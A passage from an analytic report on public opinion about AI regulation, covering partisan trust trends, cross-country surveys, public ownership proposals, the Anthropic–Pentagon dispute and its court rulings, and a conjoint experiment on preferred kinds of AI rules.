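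| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The reversal was visible by March 2025, two months after Trump took office, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, and some Democrats may have had that in mind. But most of his AI policy was still to come, so people seem more likely to have been reacting to the change of president.

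(The 2025 figures don't belong in the same series as the others. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 47% of all Americans had little or no trust, well below the 62% of 2024 and the 67% of 2026. But Pew was asking that time about trust in "the U.S." instead of confidence in its government, so the apparent dip is probably an effect of the wording.)

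Republicans fell from 70% to 61%, and Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. If people's answers depended only on whether their own party held the presidency, the parties would have swapped figures, with Republicans falling to 54% and Democrats rising to 70%. Both actual figures are worse than that, by seven points for Republicans and four for Democrats.

Across the two surveys, an average of 72% of the president's opponents lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with about 58% of the president's own side, a difference of roughly 15 points. But most people lacked confidence even when their own party was in charge, which suggests that the answers also reflect views of the institution itself. Americans' general trust in government is close to its lowest in almost seven decades of polling, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate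 AI?* Doubts about AI regulation may mostly reflect this general distrust.

Independents' answers also suggest that distrust is not only resentment of the other party's president. Fathom interviewed 2,036 people in August and September 2025 and found that only 33% of independents trusted federal agencies to ensure proper guardrails, compared with 40% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. If resentment were the only cause, independents should have fallen between the two parties, since neither is theirs. Results for independents can be unreliable, though. Annenberg first announced that 72% of independents in its spring survey said "too little", but its later tables give 61% for the same survey. The later figure is based on only 162 people, including some who named no party.

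The company figures make the reversal harder to interpret. Republicans became more confident in the companies and Democrats less, even though the companies didn't change hands in January 2025. Between the two surveys, the gap between the parties swung by 29 points on government and 13 points on companies. Democrats may have come to see the AI companies as Trump's allies, or people may feel worse about everything when the other party is in power.

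Fear of AI itself doesn't seem to explain the early reversal. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A partisan gap may be emerging, though. By October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

Party differences also depend on how much a question is about the president. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 24 points on whether "the government" has done too little, and 13 points on Navigator's question about wanting more regulation. In the 50-state survey, which asked what people expected of federal regulation, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose "not far enough".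 The comparison is rough because the dates and methods differ, but it suggests that the parties disagree less about the rules they want than about the government in office.

Even on the Harris question, people were less divided over AI than over the other issues Annenberg tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points, and more people thought the two politicians would do "about the same" on AI than on any other issue. In October, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on it.

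### Other countries

Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share who did was lowest in the United States (31%) and highest in Singapore (81%). Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were so close to the United States that the order of the three could be due to chance, as Ipsos interviewed fewer than 800 people per country on average. The share was 39% in Britain, 40% in Canada, 42% in France, 65% in India and 76% in Indonesia.

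The strength of AI law doesn't seem to explain these differences. The European Union's AI Act applies in Hungary, France, Germany, Spain and Poland, but trust ranged from 33% in Hungary to 61% in Poland, with Germany at 49%. National authorities do some of the enforcement, so people's experience of the Act won't be exactly the same in each country. Still, a 28-point spread under one law suggests that people were mostly thinking about their national government.

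In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. People who had a favorable view of one of the three were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Few respondents can have compared the three sets of rules. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%).

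Pew's 44% and Ipsos's 31% describe Americans at almost the same time. Pew's respondents could say that they trusted "the U.S." a lot or some, so the 44% includes people with only some trust. Ipsos asked whether the government would regulate "responsibly", which may have made people think about its motives. Both figures are valid, but a 13-point gap within one country suggests that small differences between countries may not mean much.

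The contrast with Southeast Asia is too big to be explained by question wording, though online surveys may exaggerate it. Stanford HAI cautions, about a different international survey, that online samples in emerging economies can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Some people may also give pollsters the safe answer where criticising the government is risky. Southeast Asians are also among the most optimistic people in the world about AI, so it is hard to tell whether they trust their governments with AI because they like AI or because they like their governments.

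### Do Americans trust the government less than the companies?

Polls differ on whether people trust the government or companies more on AI. In Pew's February survey, more people lacked confidence in the government than in companies, and Fathom also found companies ahead. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans trust AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, although more of them distrust the companies than trust them. But the government came out ahead of the companies in surveys by Verasight and Navigator. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters picked the technology industry as the best overseer of AI slightly more often than either Congress or the states, but much less often than the two combined.

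| Survey | What people judged | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, Aug–Sept 2025 | Trust to ensure proper guardrails | 42% federal agencies | 50% |
| Fox News, Dec 2025 | Who should oversee AI | 24% Congress, 26% states, 11% president | 28% |
| Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | At least some confidence to regulate effectively (government) or to develop and use AI responsibly (companies) | 25% | 33% |
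| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in a safety dispute | 49% | 16% |
| Navigator Research, Oct 2026 | Up to three bodies most trusted to regulate | 33% a new federal agency | 21% |

Most of the disagreement between surveys comes from differences in the questions. People rated the companies higher when they rated each institution separately, but preferred the government when asked who should have authority. These answers are consistent, because a voter might think that OpenAI is better at its job than Congress is at regulating and still not want OpenAI to make the final decision on whether its own model is safe.

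Pew's two questions were also about different tasks. Pew asked whether the government could regulate AI effectively and whether companies could develop and use it responsibly. The government's task may seem harder, so the eight-point gap doesn't show that Americans would rather have companies than officials write the rules.

Results also depend on how a survey describes "government". In Fathom's survey, 35% trusted elected officials in Washington, 42% trusted federal agencies and 44% trusted state agencies. Fathom's summary reports the 35% as trust in "the federal government", which makes the government look less trusted than the 42% for its agencies would. Navigator asked about a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and a new agency has no past failures for respondents to hold against it. Similarly, Quinnipiac's 74% is a judgment on the *leaders* of AI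 companies, some of whom are unpopular for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

Six days after the Commerce Department's letter restricting Anthropic's models, Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

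### The appeal of independent experts

Many Americans prefer a regulator that is neither the government nor a company. In Navigator's survey, 48% included independent experts among the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, more than chose any other option. Fathom found that 56% trusted independent experts, including 56% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies.

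These findings are easy to overstate. Fathom promotes independent bodies that would verify the safety of AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict control of advanced AI. Fathom claims in its report that people trust experts "far more than government or industry", but experts were only six points ahead of technology companies in its own figures. Fathom also described the experts as including people from groups that represent the public interest, and gave the other options no such flattering description.

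"Independent experts" is also a vague term, so people can imagine whichever experts they like. Someone would have to appoint and pay these experts, and only a government could force a company to let them in or stop a release on their advice. Respondents might be less enthusiastic if a survey described these arrangements. Navigator's respondents could choose three bodies, and many may have wanted experts to do the testing and a federal agency to act on the results. Another 17% trusted none of the listed bodies.

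### What people think companies want from regulation

Verasight found that 43% of adults thought AI companies' proposals for regulating themselves were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% said they didn't have enough information to say. Among people with an opinion, almost two-thirds thought the proposals mainly served the companies.

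The answer these people picked also included the explanation that the companies were shaping regulations to favour established firms. This is close to Stigler's theory of why industries want regulation. But Verasight offered no separate answer for people who think the companies want weak rules or none at all. Some of them presumably chose the self-interest answer as the nearest fit, so the 43% is a better measure of general suspicion than of the belief that the companies want to keep out competitors. It is also not evidence of what the companies' proposals would do, since few respondents can have studied them.

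This suspicion doesn't seem to put people off regulation. Since only 11% opposed compulsory publication of safety tests, at least three-quarters of those who suspected the companies must have supported it. The same people answered both questions, so this calculation doesn't need the assumption about matching populations used to compare Pew and Annenberg. A politician who argues that AI regulation is a scheme by big companies may convince many voters that the companies are scheming without persuading them to oppose the rules.

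### How much weight the answers can bear

Large majorities for AI rules partly reflect people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, especially on subjects they have thought little about. Fathom tested 17 "guardrails" for AI, and all of them got majority support, from 78% for keeping children safe online to 64% for a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. A universal basic income is expensive and divisive, so the 64% is hard to take at face value. The same tendency probably raised Verasight's 89%. Annenberg's question is better because it asked people to choose between too little, too much and about right, instead of asking whether they agreed with a proposal.

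Most of these polls also asked about regulation without mentioning any drawbacks. Quinnipiac did mention one when it asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour. But 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would see a slowdown as a benefit. The Fox News poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. That is a more serious trade-off, though the question did not specify how far ahead China might get or what would happen then. None of these polls asked people to accept higher prices, a delayed medical treatment or a larger federal agency in exchange for regulation.

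A sponsor can also tilt the result through how its questions describe the purpose of regulation. Google, which develops frontier models, worked with Ipsos on a survey that asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. Respondents chose advancing these fields by 58% to 41% across the countries surveyed, and by 53% to 44% in the United States. Someone who wants strict testing for dangerous models has no reason to choose protecting industries over advancing medicine. Ipsos (2026) had a respectable US sample of about 1,000 people from its standing panel, but a better sample would not have fixed the problem with the question. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, nearly three-quarters of Americans supported slow and heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

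People can also hold an opinion on AI without caring about it much. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to voters, compared with other issues, when they judge politicians. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7% included AI in December 2025, but the share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the fastest growth of any issue that year. The autumn rise came as warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news, and it may fade if there is less coverage of them.

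At 21%, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Even 21% may overstate how much AI affects votes, because a voter who ranks it fifth will probably choose a candidate based on the other four issues.

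## Attitudes to governments owning, commanding and using AI

Regulation leaves AI privately owned and limits what its owners may do with it. A government can also take a stake in AI companies, order them to supply or withdraw a model, and use AI in its own welfare offices, police forces and armies. Someone who wants strict safety tests for AI companies may dislike soldiers using the same models, so polls on regulation are a poor guide to opinion on these other powers.

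### Public ownership

In June 2026, 69% of American adults supported forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. The question was part of the Verasight survey on AI safety rules. The plan comes from a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, and support fell only to 64% when the question mentioned him, TechRadar (2026) reported.

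It is hard to tell whether these people want the government to control AI or just want a share of the money. A fund with half the shares could just collect dividends, or it could use its votes to replace the managers. The Next Web links the support to layoffs, nearly a third of which, in the first half of 2026, were in the technology sector. If that is right, the 69% mostly want redistribution, and their answer should not be read as support for a state-run AI laboratory. More people (80%) supported letting the government block a risky model. The same people answered both questions, so the order of the two figures is more reliable than either figure.

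Most Americans already supported public stakes in some companies. The Washington Times (2025) described a poll in which 62% thought the government "should have a stake" in national security firms that receive taxpayers' money. The pollster asked in the same month that President Trump announced a 10% government stake in the chipmaker Intel. That question is easier to agree with, because the public gets something in return for a subsidy.

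Politicians have not divided neatly by party either. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Hours later, according to Fortune (2026), Trump effectively endorsed the idea behind Sanders's plan. Fortune also cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies.

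### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

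Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very serious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a label the law reserves for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might instead treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

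Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. No other American company has received this label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the supply chain law. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The department had kept negotiating for a contract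 right after calling Anthropic a threat, which Lin thought inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the department's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In April, the same court had refused to suspend the label during the case. It thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

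For now, Lin's judgment stops the government from enforcing the wider ban on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business, while the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of military contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October. But a win for Anthropic may come too late to matter much to the military. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the military planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by that month.

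### How the public judged the dispute

Two days before Hegseth's deadline, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults about the dispute. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Twenty-nine percent said companies should have to give the military full access. Forty-seven percent considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, and 29% considered it necessary.

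Democrats and Republicans differed, though less than they do on many questions about Trump. ITIF (2026) reports that 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans would let companies set such limits. Republicans who had heard of the dispute were nearly evenly split, with 44% calling the penalties necessary and 39% calling them overreach.

Opinion seems to have changed little after the government acted. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters surveyed in March sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53% of voters polled by Data for Progress that month said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted military access. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, and a pollster hired by the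 other side might have asked about soldiers' lives instead of compulsion.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults' spoken answers to open questions, a method that is harder to bias than asking people to choose from a list. People from both parties praised Anthropic's refusal. Newsday (2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time during the dispute, but a free download is weak evidence of a political opinion, and the publicity alone would have brought in some new users.

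The two limits were more popular than the company's right to impose them. In early March, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults whether the military itself should adopt safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. ARI (2026) reports that 66% said yes (43% "definitely" and 23% "probably") and 18% said no. ARI is Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and it had a side in the dispute. ARI (2026) mentions that Carson signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the department. Still, the same pollster had found only 53% support for company restrictions less than two weeks earlier. Some people apparently want the government to limit itself and don't think a contractor should impose the limits.

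These questions did not cover an enemy with its own autonomous weapons. When Brookings (2018) asked 2,000 internet users about that case, 45% thought the United States should develop AI for warfare too and 25% did not. The figures are out of date, since they were collected long before ChatGPT, but a war in which the other side used such weapons could probably still change many minds.

### Who should have the final say

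Verasight's June survey seems to contradict all this. About three times as many adults wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes as wanted the companies to have it, though 35% weren't sure. In February, people had been willing to let a company refuse the Pentagon.

One explanation is that people side with whoever is more cautious. Anthropic had more public sympathy in February, when it wanted to prevent certain uses that the government wanted to allow, than in June, when the Commerce Department restricted its models. In June, people with an opinion on the case trusted the government's judgment over Anthropic's by about two to one. People probably take "safety dispute" to mean a situation roughly like the one in June, where a company wants to release a model and an official thinks it is dangerous.

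The evidence for this is limited because most respondents had no opinion on the June case. People might instead defer to the government on technical safety but not on spying. A pollster could test this by describing the same dispute to everyone and randomly varying which side wanted the restriction.

The wording also matters to the result that 80% would let the government block a model. Verasight asked about a system "found to pose a risk", which assumes somebody has already established the danger. Only 6% strongly opposed the power in that form. More people would presumably object if the company disputed the finding or if officials kept their evidence secret.

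### AI in public services

Most contact between citizens and government AI will be much duller than this, such as a benefits claim or a tax query. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked about these uses for the first time in its 2025 survey on trust in public institutions. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident and gives these averages across countries:

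| Expected outcome of government AI use | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The largest group, 35% of people, were confident of none of the six outcomes, and only 22% were confident of five or six. People were more confident that AI would make the state efficient than that it would make it fair, open or careful with their data. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the OECD cites, gives them some reason for this. The government wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud after an algorithm disproportionately singled out those with dual nationality or a migrant background.

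People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries where trust is high are not reliably more optimistic. More than 40% of people in each of Norway, Iceland and Estonia had low confidence, even though Estonia is famous for its digital public services. Age explains some of the difference between trust in AI and trust in government. The share of people confident of nothing rises from 24% of those under 30 to 41% of those aged 50 or over, though older people trust their national government slightly more.

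Confidence that the government will regulate new technologies appropriately predicted optimism better than anything else in the OECD's statistical model, including trust in the national government and the civil service. The OECD sees a possible virtuous circle, in which better rules make public AI more acceptable. That could be true, but the survey questioned everyone only once, and people who like new technology may answer both questions positively. About a quarter of respondents were neutral or had no opinion on each outcome, so many of these attitudes are probably not very firm.

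### Surveillance and hidden opinions

Some of the highest recorded approval for a state data system comes from China. Its social credit systems combine government blacklists, local schemes that score citizens' behaviour, and commercial credit ratings. Much of this is ordinary record-keeping, not AI. In *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), the political scientist Genia Kostka reported a 2018 survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users, in which 80% approved of the systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Approval was highest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people.

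A figure of 1% is suspicious in a country where criticising the state can be risky. Researchers have a way to estimate how many people hide their views, called a list experiment. They divide respondents into two groups at random. The first group sees a list of, say, three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports only *how many* are true. The second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government". Nobody says which statements are true, so an individual's opinion usually stays hidden, but the averages reveal the total:

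*estimated support = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it*

If the averages are 2.4 and 1.8, the estimate is 60%. If 80% of a similar sample say yes when asked directly, about 20% of people seem to be claiming support they don't feel.

This works only if people count honestly and if the extra statement doesn't change how they count the others. A person who answers "none" reveals that they don't support the government, so nearly everyone must be able to claim at least one of the harmless statements. The method is also imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 2 or 3 for a direct question to the same 1,000 people.

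In China the gaps are large. Robinson and Tannenberg, in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), found that direct questions raised support for the regime by about 25 points on all four measures. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), found that more than 90% supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Authoritarian rule doesn't always produce such a large gap. When Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues tested President Putin's popularity in Russia in 2015, the list estimate was around 80%, within 10 points of the direct answers. They also found signs that people undercount longer lists, which would make list experiments exaggerate how much people hide.

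Taking 25 points off Kostka's figure would leave 55% approval of social credit. This is only a rough guess, since a question about a credit system is less dangerous to answer than one about the Party. But 55% would still be a majority, so fear probably doesn't explain all of the approval. Ignorance may explain some of the rest. In an experiment with 750 Chinese students, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) found that telling students how the state could use social credit for repression reduced their support for it, so those who had approved before may have been sincere.

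### Two fears

American voters overall see Big Tech as a greater threat than big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. But Republicans and independents are split, and very conservative voters see government as the greater threat by 11 points. The Anthropic dispute is a good test of both fears because each side accused the other of seizing a power it should not have.

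Critics of Anthropic object that nobody elected its head, Dario Amodei. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they can't remove the head of an AI company or stop him from changing his terms of service. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that commanders can't plan properly around a vital system if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that Anthropic already had the protection it wanted because mass surveillance of Americans is illegal.

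Anthropic's lawyer replied in May that the department could have bought another model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), which covered the appeals court hearing. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude, so it is hard to say it had a veto over military operations. But this argument depends on competition. If one company had a model far better than all the others, its refusal would be close to a veto, and the government's case for compelling it would be much stronger.

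People who fear the state more can point out that rulers have always needed many others to carry out their orders. Police officers, clerks and soldiers can refuse, leak or stall, and a president who wanted to spy on every opponent would need thousands of them to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might have refused. Limiting a government to "all lawful uses" of AI offers little protection if the law was written when watching everyone was too expensive to try.

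Yet a company's conscience is a weak defence against such a government. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, conclude that the public should not rely on either side. If people find autonomous weapons or mass surveillance unacceptable, they should get laws passed against them, and if they dislike how the government treated Anthropic, they should strengthen the legal protections in government purchasing. This seems right, and it fits the polls in which the limits were more popular than the company's right to set them. But the officials who would have to obey these laws are the ones people are worried about, and courts have difficulty checking secret military work.

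Public ownership could make this problem worse. If the government had held a controlling share of Anthropic's votes, it could have replaced the company's managers and dropped both limits, and there would have been no lawsuit for a judge to decide.

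## What survey experiments and citizen panels add

Suppose polls show that 80% of people support compulsory safety tests for AI models and 80% want new AI products sooner. At least 60% must want both. If the tests delay the products, legislators have to choose between them, and the polls don't show which one people would give up, because respondents weren't asked. The survey in which all 17 proposed "guardrails" for AI won majorities has the same weakness.

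In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of a question or text. The groups are then alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the version they saw must be the cause. In a conjoint experiment, researchers ask people to choose between two proposals and randomly vary every feature of each, so people sometimes have to give up one thing they like to get another. Survey experiments are still uncommon in research on attitudes to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments.

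### A choice between eight kinds of rule

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 adults in seven countries chose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The eight possible proposals differed in whether they aimed to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen AI innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

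Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short account of the benefits and risks in each field. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

Lundgren and Tallberg report the choices as marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is the percentage of proposals with that feature that people chose, whatever the other features were. If people saw 1,000 proposals aimed at safety and 1,000 aimed at innovation, and chose 560 of the safety proposals and 440 of the others, the marginal means would be 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points. Governments would develop about half of the proposals in each group, so a general liking for government couldn't produce the gap.

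The real gap was also 12 points in favour of safety. People preferred government authorities to firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each.

These gaps look smaller than the preferences behind them. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. If both aimed at safety, people had to choose one safety proposal and reject another, which pulls the marginal mean towards 50%. Only the other 57% of pairs could reveal a preference about purpose. The exact gap was 12.5 points, so

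*gap when the purposes differed = 12.5 / 0.57 ≈ 22 points*

In other words, when the two proposals had different purposes, about 61% chose safety and 39% chose innovation. The same calculation gives government rules and international rules only about 53% each.

The ratings differed much less than the choices. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that the most popular combination (safety, government, international) scored about 4.8 out of 7 and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) about 4.5. People mildly supported every combination, as they do in ordinary polls, and showed what they preferred only when they had to choose.

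Many respondents answered carelessly, and about 39% failed a check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. People also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, an effect nearly as large as their preference for safety over innovation. This carelessness can't create a false preference for safety, because safety and innovation proposals came first equally often, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

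The preference for government is more fragile. It was 3 or 4 points stronger in the second and third topics people saw than in the first, which implies a gap of only about half a point in the first. The preference for safety stayed roughly the same throughout.

### Seven countries

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and "unclear" means the gap could be due to chance.

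| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (unclear) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (unclear) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (unclear) | 1.6 (unclear) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (unclear) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The differences between countries are larger than the averages suggest. Britons and Germans strongly preferred safety, while Chinese respondents had almost no preference between the two purposes. The Indian results are less certain than the others because few people with little education joined the online panel, so some of those who joined were given 17 times the weight of an average respondent.

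Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government authority. Some may have thought it unwise to favour companies over the state, although they chose whole proposals, so a single choice didn't show which feature had decided it.

The purpose of a rule mattered about six times as much to Americans as who would develop it. They chose national safety rules developed by companies about 57% of the time, but national innovation rules developed by the government only 43% of the time. People who distrust both institutions might be expected to choose roughly this way, since neither developer appeals to them much and they can still choose by purpose. A politician could therefore lose more support by presenting a law as a boost for innovation than by letting companies draft it, at least if voters believed that the companies' draft would make them safer.

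### What trust in government changed

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. People with high confidence in their national government scored only 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence, after adjustment for country, age, education, income, ideology and other differences. That gap could be due to chance, and the true gap is unlikely to be more than about 0.3 points. By comparison, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

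People who trusted their government more did have a stronger preference for government, rather than firms, to write the rules. This supports the idea that distrust leads people to want different regulators instead of less regulation, but the comparison was exploratory and the researchers could not randomly assign trust.

In contrast, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 American survey of 1,099 people, found that those with more trust in government were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in the national government in general, while the American survey measured trust in the government to regulate and control AI and covered harsher measures. Someone who distrusts officials can agree that AI "requires regulation" but hesitate to give those officials the power to ban a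 technology.

The broad finding is that general distrust of government does little to reduce support for regulation in principle. It may reduce support for the strongest powers, where the narrower kind of trust probably matters more.

### Is policy out of line with what people want?

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They describe the American approach as combining innovation, company self-regulation and national rules, the least popular of the eight combinations. They think the European Union comes closest to the most popular one.

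For the United States, the claim is right about the purpose of regulation, but its other parts are weak. When safety and innovation competed, about 65% of American choices favoured safety, whereas the federal government has mostly put innovation first. But Americans only slightly preferred government authority and had no clear preference between national and international rules. A Fox News poll in May 2026 found voters similarly divided on coordinating AI rules with other countries, with 51% in favour and 49% against. The claim's description of American policy also leaves out state safety laws, which place binding duties on developers.

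Lundgren and Tallberg consider Chinese policy out of line with the preference for international rules, but that preference comes from the combined responses of all seven countries. Their Chinese respondents preferred national rules and government authority, and didn't clearly put safety first. Chinese policy matches those preferences fairly well.

Participants in the experiment also didn't have to weigh safety against its drawbacks, since each proposal stated only a purpose and didn't mention that safer AI might arrive later or cost more. "Regulation to strengthen innovation" may also sound odd to people who think of regulation as protection, so some of them may have chosen safety because it made more sense as a reason for having rules. None of the three topics was specifically about frontier models, and people who want safety first in policing might still have no firm opinion about how to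 test a model that could help someone design a virus.

The people closest to power may have different preferences from everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The privileged group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If this is right, officials who favour innovation may be listening to people like themselves. But people with high incomes and degrees made up a much larger share of the Chinese and Indian samples than of the German one. Since Chinese respondents cared least about safety and most about government authority, differences between countries may explain some of the apparent class gap.

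### The argument about lost innovation

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 Americans, who read briefings and arguments for and against several proposals before giving their opinion. Experts from both sides had checked the material.

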